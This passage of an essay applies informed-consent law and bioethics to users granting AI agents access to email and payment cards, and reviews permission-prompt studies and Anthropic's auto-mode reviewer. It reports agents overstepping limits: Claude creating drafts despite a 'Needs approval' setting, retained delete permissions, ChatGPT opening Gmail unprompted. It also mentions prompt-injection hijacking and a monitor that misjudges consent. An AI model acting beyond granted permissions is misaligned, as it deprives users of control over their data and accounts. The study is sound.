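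The UK Supreme Court formally gave up the professional standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, and so faced a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician knew this, and knew she was anxious about the delivery. The doctor did not mention the risk because she believed most women told of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered a catastrophic injury from lack of oxygen.

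The court adopted the reasonable person standard and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. The addition came from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), in which a woman already blind in one eye had asked anxiously about the risks of an operation that could blind the other.

For AI agents, the professional standard would be the worst of the three. Software companies customarily provide roughly a list of permissions and a link to the terms, so a company could meet the standard by doing the same. Both Spence and Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician kept quiet because they expected the truth to change the patient's answer. A company that profits when people connect their mailboxes has the same reason to keep quiet, but it can't claim to be protecting anyone's health.

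The addition from *Rogers* may matter more for agents than for doctors. The D.C. Circuit rejected a purely individual standard because a doctor can hardly know what each patient would consider important. But an agent often has a record of what its user cares about. If Helen once told her assistant that a former partner had broken into her email, the company has reason to know that she would want to be told which of its staff can open her messages, even if most subscribers would not ask.

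The reasonable person standard, with the addition, seems right for a mailbox, even though customers do not depend on a software company the way patients depend on their doctors. That difference is a reason to ask less of software companies, since the D.C. Circuit partly based the duty to disclose on the patient's dependence, which it called "well-nigh abject" and contrasted with arm's-length business dealings. Helen is not ill, and she can cancel. But she depends on the company for information about as much as Canterbury depended on Spence, because only the company knows where her messages go and what its security tests found. The standard also requires little disclosure for small grants, because few facts about a small grant would affect anyone's decision.

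Professional opinion still helps decide which alternatives to mention. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor need discuss only reasonable alternatives, and that a treatment is reasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the doctor's view that it is, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable*. The security engineering principle of *least privilege*, that a program should get only the access its task requires, could similarly help decide which alternatives a user hears about. If engineers would agree that the assistant could plan the trip from a few forwarded messages, Helen should be told about that option, even if the company would rather she didn't choose it.

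### When does silence invalidate consent?

These cases mostly concern negligence, which is about the doctor's conduct. Canterbury had missed the one-year deadline for suing over an unauthorized operation, so his remaining disclosure claim was that Spence had carelessly failed to warn him. To win such a claim, a patient must show that the undisclosed risk came about and harmed him, and that a prudent person in his position would have refused the treatment if properly informed. The judges chose this objective test because they did not trust an injured patient to say, in hindsight, what he would have decided.

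Dougherty uses what he calls the Facilitative Duty Principle to address the separate question of whether Helen's yes released the company from its duty. He begins with a case adapted from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site is injured. The pedestrian chose to go in, but his responsibility for the injury depends not only on his state of mind but also on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took precautions and publicized the danger. They had duties to put him in a good enough position to choose, which Dougherty calls *facilitative duties*. If he walked in because they had put up no warning, they cannot defend themselves by pointing out that he chose to.

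The general principle applies when one party has a duty to help another make a decision, and its breach of that duty explains what the other person decided. The first party then cannot use the decision to justify interfering with the other person's body, property or anything else under that person's authority.

Dougherty then applies the principle to consent, using the case of a physician who does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile, but he signs the consent form and has the operation. His signature resulted from the physician's failure to inform him, so the physician cannot rely on it and wrongs him by operating.

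Suppose that contractors working for Helen's company read a sample of customers' messages to check the assistant's work. The company does not tell Helen, who clicks Allow but would have refused if she had known. Nobody ever reads her messages. She would have no negligence claim under *Canterbury*, since the undisclosed risk never came about. On Dougherty's principle, though, her consent is invalid from the start, and the company wrongs her even when only its software opens her mail. This can be true even if the company did not deceive her. Dougherty mentions a researcher who hands out no information sheets because he believes that nobody reads them. The researcher still fails in his duty, although he deceives nobody.

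Consent can also remain valid when a duty to disclose is breached. If the missing fact would have made no difference to Helen, the company has acted carelessly, but its silence did not cause her to agree. Consent can also survive when the duty exists for someone else's benefit. In another of Dougherty's cases, a political candidate illegally conceals a donation from a foundation. A neighbour who detests the foundation invites him to dinner, which she would not have done had she known about the donation. The candidate has done wrong, but he is not trespassing, because the disclosure rules exist to inform the public about who funds politicians, not to help people choose their guests.

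Similarly, if a law required AI companies to publish their electricity use and Helen's company did not, a subscriber who would have refused on environmental grounds could complain that the company broke the law, but probably not that it trespassed in her mailbox. It is not always clear which facts a person must be told for her consent to be valid. Dougherty thinks that a research participant with strong views about complicity might be entitled to know that a tobacco company is funding the study, and a subscriber who had asked about electricity would be in a similar position. He leaves open whose perspective should be used to determine what a person must be told. The reasonable person standard, together with the addition from *Rogers*, is one way to settle that.

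### Consent as communication

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) describe consent as something two people do together, by communicating well enough for one to waive an obligation the other owes. They argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that making it more specific does not always make it better. Dougherty reads them as saying that a patient must understand whatever the doctor must disclose. In Dougherty's own view, a company that has taken all reasonable steps to explain something has met its duty to disclose, even if the explanation fails. Whether the user understands enough to consent is a separate question.

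The difference matters in practice for software, because a company can easily prove that a notice appeared on Helen's screen at 9:14, but this is poor evidence of communication. The UK Supreme Court similarly said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she cannot be expected to grasp, or by routinely demanding a signature. Dougherty points out an uncomfortable consequence of the communication view. Patients regularly misunderstand what doctors tell them, so much of the consent in medicine would be invalid. Still, the view explains why a forty-page notice can be a worse disclosure than a one-page notice, even though it contains more facts.

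According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manson and O'Neill also argue that doctors don't need to list risks in advance to prevent abuse and restore trust, as long as patients can easily get the information if they suspect abuse. An agent could easily offer this by keeping a readable log of every message it opens. The log would come too late to inform Helen's first decision, because it would only list messages the assistant had already opened. But people who use agents make these decisions repeatedly, and the log could inform her next one.

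### From an operation to a mailbox

Medical disclosure usually covers the nature and purpose of a procedure, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Each item has a counterpart for a grant of access:

| Medical item | For a grant of access |
|---|---|
| Nature | The account, data or money involved; everything the access makes possible, as well as what the agent plans to do; who receives the data; how long access lasts |
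| Purpose | The user's task, and any use the provider makes of the access for itself |
| Risks | Mistakes, hijacking by malicious content, and exposure of private material, with the largest likely loss |
| Benefits | What the agent can do with this access that it could not do without it |
| Alternatives | Narrower access, doing part of the task by hand, or refusing, and what would happen then |

The first row differs most from medicine. A patient who agrees to a knee operation does not usually give the surgeon the means to operate on her heart, but a connection that lets an agent find one invitation will often let it open every message in the account. A request that describes only what the agent plans to do therefore leaves out most of the access the user is granting.

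The assistant's short request told Helen the nature and purpose of the grant in outline. If she already knew the rest, it had no need to add anything. For a subscriber who did not, an adequate notice might read like this:

> The assistant will search your mailbox for the wedding invitation and your booking confirmations. This connection lets it open every message you have, including private letters from other people and password resets. It cannot send or delete anything. It copies the messages it opens to our servers, where we keep them for 30 days. Our support staff can read them if you report a problem. We do not use them for advertising or training. The assistant can spend up to 500 dollars on this card. It might book the wrong train, or a room you can't cancel. Someone could also send you an email designed to trick it into revealing your messages or misspending the money. In testing,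 we stop most but not all of these attacks. With access to your mail, the assistant can find the dates and places by itself. Instead of connecting your mailbox, you can forward the invitation and confirmations, which takes a few minutes. You can disconnect the mailbox or the card at any time in Settings.

This disclosure takes about a minute to read. It leaves out how the language model works, which would not affect most people's decision, and that the hotel may disappoint, which everyone knows. It includes password resets because a small chance of losing control of a bank account could easily matter to someone, as a one percent chance of paralysis did. It gives no odds of an attack because the company probably can't calculate them for one person's mailbox. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors cannot judge whether a risk is material from its percentage alone, because the effect on the patient's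 life and the available alternatives also matter.

The full explanation suits the moment when Helen connects the mailbox. Later prompts could mention only what has changed, since nobody should have to read this much before every action. She may also decline to hear it, as a patient may choose not to discuss risks. A company has a much weaker case for withholding the risks on its own initiative. Doctors may withhold a risk when disclosing it would itself seriously harm the patient's health, but both courts denied that this lets a doctor conceal a risk to prevent a choice the doctor dislikes. Worry about scaring off new subscribers is an even weaker reason for concealment.

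### What do products tell their users?

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users control what agents may do, published between 2024 and 2026. They classified each by how users state their preferences, how the system turns these into rules and how it enforces the rules. In late May and early June 2026, they also tested five commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's ChatGPT chat mode, ChatGPT agent mode and Codex. Using accounts created for the purpose, they gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder. They ran tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the access and checked whether it had ended.

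The researchers' most troubling result for disclosure concerned a setting in the Claude chatbot that let users mark each kind of action "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". When creating email drafts was set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created one without asking, and a log in the browser recorded that the action required no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. The only way they found to stop it was to withdraw access to the tool.

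Arguably, the researchers permitted the draft itself when they asked for an email, since a plain instruction can be a grant. But the setting also shapes what a user expects to happen later. Someone who connects a mailbox because she wrongly expects to approve each action has agreed to the connection on a false basis, even if she wanted every action the agent takes. On Dougherty's principle, this could invalidate her entire grant of access if she would not have connected the mailbox otherwise.

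The other products had different gaps. Claude Cowork warned users when it asked for permission to delete files, but contrary to the warning, an old session kept the permission and could use it again if the user reopened it. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw this permission except through the computer's operating system, where possible, or by uninstalling the app. They found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required. Codex did better, since its automatic review of actions was off by default and users could see and change the setting, although turning it on applied it to every tool in the session.

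The academic proposals also have gaps. Twelve of the 21 try to reduce the work of setting permissions, and five of those predict what the user would allow from her request and its context, without asking her to state any rules. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Just one treats the agent's provider as a possible threat to the user's data. The designs mostly protect users from hackers and malfunctioning agents, so there is little reason for them to include an explanation of what the provider itself will do with users' mail, which many people would probably want to know first.

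Michael and Roesner showed that even an attentive user could be wrong about when an agent would ask for her permission and how long its access would last. They studied controls and did not systematically check whether products explained risks and alternatives. They also could not see inside the commercial systems, and companies may have changed these products since.

### Risks that nobody can list in advance

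Even a very careful company could not give Helen a complete list of risks, because nobody can list an agent's steps in advance. Her assistant might enter her home address on a booking site that nobody at the company has heard of.

Dougherty's account allows for ignorance of this kind. In his example, one researcher gives a patient a radium enema in 1900 after disclosing every risk he knows of, and another does so in 2000 without mentioning radiation. Only the second breaches a duty, because people must disclose only what they can reasonably be expected to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists likewise accept that someone can give informed consent to research whose side effects are not yet known. On this reasoning, perhaps the company need only admit that it cannot foresee everything.

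But the company's ignorance is rarely as excusable as the researcher's in 1900. The company has presumably run the assistant many thousands of times and can check what it did. If a week of testing would have revealed that the assistant gives out home addresses too freely, the company should have known.

The comparison with research is also limited because, with an agent, both the procedure and its effects are unknown. A drug trial's protocol fixes the dose and schedule, and the main unknown is how the body will respond. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a similar problem with data used to train generative AI. A voice actor agrees to the use of recordings for audiobooks, but the resulting model could imitate the actor endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. They conclude that informed consent becomes impossible because nobody can foresee what the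 system will produce.

That conclusion is too strong for agents, because a grant of access can have limits that hold whatever the agent does. The company cannot tell Helen which hotel the assistant will book, but it can tell her that the assistant cannot charge more than 500 dollars to the card. Dougherty argues that people can take on risks they do not fully understand, as long as they know that bad outcomes are possible and roughly how likely and how bad they are. He has in mind a patient who cannot follow the doctor's explanation, but the idea extends to risks that the provider cannot describe either. If Helen reads only the familiar warning that "AI can make mistakes", she learns that bad outcomes are possible, but not how likely or how bad they are. If she also knows the spending limit, she knows how bad one of those outcomes could be, and published test results could give her some idea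 of how likely they are.

The risks of mailbox access are harder to explain. If the assistant could send mail as well as read it, someone who hijacked the assistant could reset Helen's other passwords and impersonate her to her bank, and the company could not give even a rough upper limit on the damage. Early medical trials also expose people to risks that are hard to measure, but an ethics committee normally reviews the study before anyone enrols, and participants may withdraw at any point. Helen has no such committee, and her right to disconnect the assistant is of little use if it has sent forty emails by the time she looks.

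Admitting uncertainty therefore seems enough only when the company can also tell Helen roughly how much she stands to lose. If it can't, it should first narrow the access until it can, for example by hiding password-reset messages from the assistant and removing its ability to send. Some tasks will still lead to situations the notice didn't describe. Whether the original permission covers them is a separate question, but the company can at least have the agent tell Helen what has come up. The UK Supreme Court described a doctor's duty to inform as a dialogue. A surgeon who finds something unexpected during an operation usually can't continue that dialogue because the patient is unconscious, but Helen's assistant can nearly always stop and ask her.

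## How much must that person understand?

An assistant that stops to ask gives Helen a chance to understand what it is about to do, but she may not take it. Suppose it asks for her approval forty times while planning the trip, mostly for small things such as opening a timetable. Its forty-first request is to upload a photo of her passport, which it found in an old email, to a booking site it has not used before. The request is short and accurate, but Helen clicks Allow without reading it. Whether she has permitted the upload depends on how much a person must understand for a yes to count, and philosophers disagree about that.

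### Understanding everything that matters

Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) takes the most demanding position. According to Dougherty's summary, a person must know that she is authorizing something and understand the action's nature, purpose, risks, benefits, and alternatives. Her understanding must be substantial but need not be complete, so Helen would not need to know how the booking site stores its files.

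This position fits their idea that authorizing something means accepting some responsibility for it. If a criminal later used Helen's passport to open a bank account, it would be odd to hold her partly responsible when she never knew the passport had left her mailbox.

Few people understand this much, even in medicine. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich 2021) cites a study of American cancer patients in clinical trials. Twenty-nine percent wrongly agreed that their trial treatment had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. Sixty-four percent did not recognize that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. On the demanding view, many of these patients did not validly consent, and research should stop until everyone enrolled can pass a test, though hardly anyone calls for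 that.

Millum and Bromwich also describe a panel of experts who agreed on a list of facts that people must understand before they give samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for research. The experts then learned that a third of potential participants did not understand the whole list, even after review and retesting. For each of several facts, more than 30 percent of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who did not understand it. This suggests that many people who endorse the demanding view do not quite believe it, but it does not refute the view, because the experts may simply have wanted the research to go ahead.

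### A basic grasp, fairly explained

In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), Sreenivasan argues that the usual view confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard, makes researchers solely responsible for participants' comprehension, and would end many studies that are otherwise ethical. In an earlier version, published in 2003 and quoted by Dougherty, Sreenivasan held that participants need to understand only what consent means and a basic description of what will happen to them, such as injections. On this account, researchers must take reasonable steps to explain the rest, but participants don't have to understand it.

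Part of this argument applies poorly to AI agents. According to Millum and Bromwich in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Sreenivasan has in mind trials that independent reviewers have judged to be in the participant's interests, so agreeing without understanding is no more worrying than refusing without understanding. But no independent reviewer has judged whether uploading her passport is in Helen's interests.

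Millum and Bromwich defend a similar position without relying on reviewers. A person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. The last requires both parties to share an understanding of how their rights will change. In one of their examples, a patient agrees to let a doctor "draw" his blood because he thinks she is an amateur artist who wants to sketch it, so he has not permitted her to use a needle.

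In a harder case, Vincent agrees to have a needle put in his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the thin kind used for blood tests, but the doctor uses a much larger one. The consent form described the larger needle, and Vincent would have refused it had he known. Millum and Bromwich say that his consent covers only what he and the doctor both took "needle" to mean. If he took it to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the large one. If he took it to mean the thin kind and the doctor meant any medical needle, he has permitted only the thin kind. If he took it to mean the thin kind and she specifically meant the large one, they have failed to communicate and he has permitted nothing.

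The phrase "access to your mail" can be misunderstood in the same way. If the company means every message but Helen thinks it means only messages about the trip, the company may read only the trip messages, because those are the only ones both understood the phrase to cover.

On this view, the other party must disclose known risks, but the person does not have to understand them. Millum and Bromwich describe Miguel, a man with lung cancer who joins an early trial of a vaccine. His doctor carefully explains the risks, but a week later he says he is sure the injection is safe because she is a doctor. Millum and Bromwich still consider his consent valid.

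Millum and Bromwich support this with two drug trials that resemble Dougherty's two radium enemas. In the first, the researcher discloses the two risks she knows about. In the second, she also knows about a third and hides it. The participant understands the same facts in both, but his consent seems valid only in the first. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the researcher in the second trial invalidates his consent by controlling his decision, and that his ignorance of the third risk does not matter in itself. But this doesn't show that a person can validly consent while understanding no risks, because the participant understood two.

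### A good enough position to choose

Dougherty offers a case in which nobody hides anything. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee under a damaged shelter. A medic could move the refugee now, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis. The medic could instead wait for engineers, who could do so safely, but there is a 10 percent chance that the shelter would collapse first and kill the refugee. A third option is to prop up the shelter with a beam that would crush the refugee's foot. The two share no language, so the medic can only use gestures to offer to move the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

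The refugee has a basic grasp of the offer, and the medic has explained as much as possible. But Dougherty thinks the thumbs-up does not justify the move, because the refugee does not know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic must instead do what is best for the refugee, as if the refugee were unconscious.

Dougherty explains this with the *Absolute Position Principle*. If you know that someone made a choice because she was not in a good enough position to make it, you cannot use that choice to justify interfering with her person or property. The principle supplements his Facilitative Duty Principle, which covers failures to give the help one owes. How good her position must be depends on the decision. The standard should be high enough to protect people without stopping them from doing worthwhile things together.

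Dougherty's view does not require full understanding. A person who ignores a fair explanation can be responsible for her own ignorance, like a walker who reads only the word "Warning" on a sign and enters the site anyway. He also allows people to accept risks they understand only roughly, but he doubts that they can take responsibility for being unaware that a major risk or an alternative exists.

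All these positions seem to require at least a basic understanding of the act, and Dougherty raises an objection even to that. In Dougherty's example, Taylor asks permission to surprise Cameron by doing something unannounced. Cameron agrees, and seems to have consented without knowing what Taylor will do. If it is enough to understand the act as "a surprise", the requirement to understand its nature rules out almost nothing.

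A defender of the requirement can reply that Cameron has a rough class of surprises in mind and consents to anything in it. A punch would be surprising, but Cameron could fairly complain that they had not agreed to it. Dougherty then imagines that Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm, which makes the fingers curl in a way Cameron did not know was possible. The defender might say that Cameron has not consented to this, but has made it permissible by wanting a new experience. Dougherty thinks this defence probably works, but he finds the dispute so evenly balanced that he endorses the requirement only tentatively.

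People often give agents permission in general terms. Someone who tells an agent to "sort out my inbox" probably has in mind filing, unsubscribing and perhaps deleting advertisements. The agent should ask before doing anything she is unlikely to have had in mind, such as deleting ten years of family letters or doing something she did not know software could do.

### How people answer permission prompts

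Bair (2026), in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent*, observes that medical institutions treat understanding as a private mental state produced by receiving information, and so presume that patients who are given adequate information will understand it. Permission prompts rest on the same presumption, which researchers had reason to doubt long before AI agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite work by Felt and colleagues (2012) on Android phones as evidence that people pay limited attention to permissions and understand them poorly.

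The largest body of data on agents concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent by August 2026. Most of the commands were probably safe, so careful users would have approved most of them too. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Users may read plans because they describe the work in terms that matter to them. They may also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

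To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused 6 that the reviewer missed.

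The 13.6 percent figure may understate how careful real users are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so some may have read the destructive command and approved it because it could not harm anything they cared about. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but Anthropic does not say that it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who saw it after 50 others may have been quicker to approve prompts from the start. Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its own automated reviewer. But even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would approve more than half of them.

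*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

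| Permission design | People | Average prompts | Average total time | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| A model decides what to ask about | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 133 of 199 excessive actions. They blocked significantly fewer than the group that reviewed every action, but their difference from the model group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

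Some of these approvals may not be failures. A traveller who is offered a lounge pass may decide that she wants one, and her yes is then a new grant that could be valid. Not all the approvals look like that, since about a quarter of outcomes in the first two groups conflicted with what participants had said beforehand about the same actions. The group that judged every action spent about eight seconds on each, which is enough to read a sentence but not to think much about it. However, the day was fictional and no real money was at stake. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, although the result was similar without those recruits.

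Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. About a third had become less careful over time, though 77 percent checked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another approved an action, and the agent did something other than what the interviewee expected.

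The survey respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so they probably overstated how careful they were. Seventy-three percent said they fully understood how agents behave, but 63 percent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may keep approving requests because they are tired or facing deadlines, so software that learns from past clicks could wrongly record those approvals as preferences.

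### Does a reflexive click count as consent?

What each position implies about Helen's click depends on how much of the prompt she took in:

| What Helen does | Faden and Beauchamp | Sreenivasan; Millum and Bromwich | Dougherty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees that her passport will be uploaded, but ignores a clear warning about identity theft | Invalid consent | Valid consent | Valid if she is responsible for ignoring the warning and knows roughly what she is risking |
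| Knows she is permitting something, but takes in nothing else | Invalid consent | Invalid consent to the upload | Invalid if the stream of prompts explains her click; less clear if she ignored a single fair request |
| Presses Enter while typing and never notices the prompt | No consent | No consent | No consent |

Helen's forty-first click belongs in the middle row. On Faden and Beauchamp's view, the click may satisfy the company's rules, but she has not authorized the upload because she does not know about it.

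The result is the same on the basic-grasp view, though that view might seem more forgiving. Helen and the company do not share an understanding of what she is permitting. She might have a rough class of actions in mind, as Cameron did, but after forty requests for timetables and the like, that class would include another timetable and not her passport. On this view, people can ignore the risks of a request and still give valid consent, but they cannot ignore the request itself.

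Dougherty thinks it matters why Helen did not read the prompt. If it had been the only prompt that day, she could hardly complain that nobody told her, and she might have waived her right to know the details. But Dougherty also tentatively requires a basic grasp of what one is consenting to, and lacking that would still count against her consent. In fact, the prompt came after forty trivial ones, so the company helped to wear down her attention. If the company also knows that people rarely read prompts by that stage, then under the Absolute Position Principle it may not rely on her click.

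The company seems to have a weak defence if it argues that it knows only how people behave in general, not whether Helen was paying attention. If 19 out of 20 people miss a warning, a company cannot treat every click as if it came from the one person who noticed it. Anthropic's results, which other companies can also read, suggest that the share of people who miss a warning could be about that high late in a long session.

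Dougherty's account seems the best fit for permission prompts, because it distinguishes a careless user from one the product has made careless. It also explains why asking more often can make consent worse. Most clicks may still be valid grants under this account. Helen permitted the assistant to open timetables when she asked it to plan the trip, so approving each one adds little. The problem is with actions that go beyond her request, for which the company most needs her permission.

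### Letting software review the actions

Anthropic responded to reflexive clicking by asking users for approval much less often. In *auto mode*, software reviews most actions in the user's place. Anthropic explains that routine actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. A fast filter checks the rest, and a slower model examines whatever the filter flags. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user starts getting prompts again.

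Deciding to use such a reviewer could be better consent than hundreds of clicks. Helen may not be able to judge each command, but she can understand that software will check her assistant's actions and sometimes make mistakes. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorize a doctor to make all her treatment decisions, though they think this is uncommon. On the basic-grasp view, Helen could likewise authorize the reviewer if she knew what kinds of action it could approve. Dougherty's view would also require her to have a rough idea of how often the reviewer fails and how bad the results could be.

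The safety evidence supports this reply. Besides the experiment with testers, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Also, without auto mode there would often be no review at all, because many users had already given standing permissions that covered almost any command.

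However, many users never make the considered decision this argument depends on. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had never chosen a setting received a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. A person who overlooks a notice has not authorized a reviewer to decide for her, even if Anthropic could reasonably defend the default as improving a safety feature.

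The reviewer is also weak at judging consent. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise error rate, but they show why catching 89 percent of clearly dangerous commands does not establish that users permitted everything else. An agent can also exceed its permission without doing damage, for example by reading a private letter.

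Another objection is that the company that supplies the agent also supplies the software that checks it, and benefits when agents work longer without interruption. Helen might sensibly trust this reviewer to stop her assistant from deleting files. But if the company wanted to keep more of her mail, the reviewer's approval would be much harder to accept, because the company would in effect be giving itself permission.

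Finally, the argument compares the reviewer with people who barely read the prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and says it should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. Better prompts might make more people careful, but showing fewer prompts may not be enough. In Yan's experiment, people whose model handled the routine actions still approved 46 percent of the excessive ones, compared with 40 percent among those who judged all 18 actions. The session was short, so it is weak evidence about fatigue over hours of use.

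The high rejection rate for plans suggests changing what assistants ask people about. Helen might have noticed the passport if the assistant had shown her a short plan listing every document it meant to send and who would receive it. If it later needed to send another document, it could show her the revised plan.

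## When does deception make a grant invalid?

A plan that lists every document and recipient helps Helen only if it is true. Suppose the assistant tells her that its plan is to send her passport photo to the hotel because the hotel needs it for check-in, and she approves. If the photo goes to a data broker instead, she did not permit that. If it goes to the hotel but the hotel never needed it, she knew what would happen to the photo but agreed for a false reason. Courts have often treated these two cases differently, and philosophers disagree about whether they should.

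### Lies about the act and lies about the reason

Lawyers call deception about what someone is permitting *fraud in the factum*, and deception about a reason for permitting it *fraud in the inducement*. In criminal law, the traditional rule is that only fraud in the factum defeats consent. *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty 2013) quotes the criminal law scholar Rollin Perkins's explanation that "what happened is not that for which consent was given". A patient who agrees to a medical examination has not consented to a sexual act that a doctor disguises as one. But under the traditional rule, someone who agrees to sex because the other person falsely claims to be rich has consented.

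How the rule applies depends heavily on how one describes the act. A man who has sex with a woman by impersonating her husband commits a crime because, on the usual theory, his deception changes the nature of the act into adultery. Many other lies could be said to change the act in the same way. If Helen permitted the assistant "to read my mail", a lie about why it will read her mail concerns only her reason for agreeing, but if her permission was "to read my mail to plan my trip", the lie concerns the act itself. The company writes the request, so it could turn most of its lies into fraud in the inducement by describing the access broadly.

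### The contract rule

Contract law gives more help to people who agreed for a false reason. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, another of the American Law Institute's summaries, covers misrepresentation in sections 162 to 164. Under section 163, a person who signs something because of a misrepresentation about its character or essential terms has not agreed to it if she neither knew nor had a reasonable chance to learn the truth. This is contract law's version of fraud in the factum. The agreement is *void*, meaning it never had any effect.

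Section 164 makes other agreements *voidable*, meaning they hold until the deceived party cancels them. She can cancel if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation by the other party led her to agree and she was justified in relying on it. Under Section 162, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker intends it to secure agreement and knows either that it is false or that he lacks the confidence or grounds he claims to have. Much as with a doctor's disclosures, it is material if it would probably sway a reasonable person, or if the speaker knows it would probably sway the person he is addressing.

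A misrepresentation does not need to be both fraudulent and material. A deliberate lie can be enough even if the fact would not sway a reasonable person, although, according to the Restatement's commentary, a person is probably not justified in relying on a fact of only peripheral importance. An honest mistake can also be enough if the fact is material. For example, if a seller sincerely but wrongly says that a house has no termites, the buyer can usually cancel the sale even though the seller has not committed fraud. Lawyers call this kind of mistake *innocent misrepresentation*.

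Helen's subscription is a contract, so these rules determine whether she can get out of it. They fit her grant of mailbox access less well. If the grant were merely voidable, a company that got it by lying would apparently have permission to read her letters until she found out. Revoking access then would not undo the reading, whereas a buyer who cancels a purchase can get her money back. Trespass law is a closer model because it deals with whether the entry itself was wrongful.

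### Fake patients, meter readers and stored email

In 1993 the ABC television programme *PrimeTime Live* sent seven people with hidden cameras to pose as patients at offices of the Desnick Eye Center, a chain that performed cataract surgery. Doctors told four of the five old enough for Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, that they needed surgery. A professor of ophthalmology hired by the programme disagreed. The clinic sued for trespass, among other things.

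Judge Richard Posner (1995), in *J.H. Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies, Incorporated*, accepted that the clinic would have turned the fake patients away had it known why they came, but he rejected the trespass claim. If every such lie invalidated consent, a restaurant critic who hid his identity would be a trespasser, and so would a dinner guest who only pretended to be a friend. But a busybody who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is a trespasser. Since all of these people deceive someone, Posner distinguished them by the interest that trespass law protects, which is control over one's property. The restaurant owner wants customers, and the critic is one. The homeowner does not want strangers in her house unless they have a job to do there. The fake patients had entered offices that were open to anyone seeking an eye examination, and had recorded only their own conversations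 with the doctors. Posner admitted that the lines he drew between such cases were "not even inevitable".

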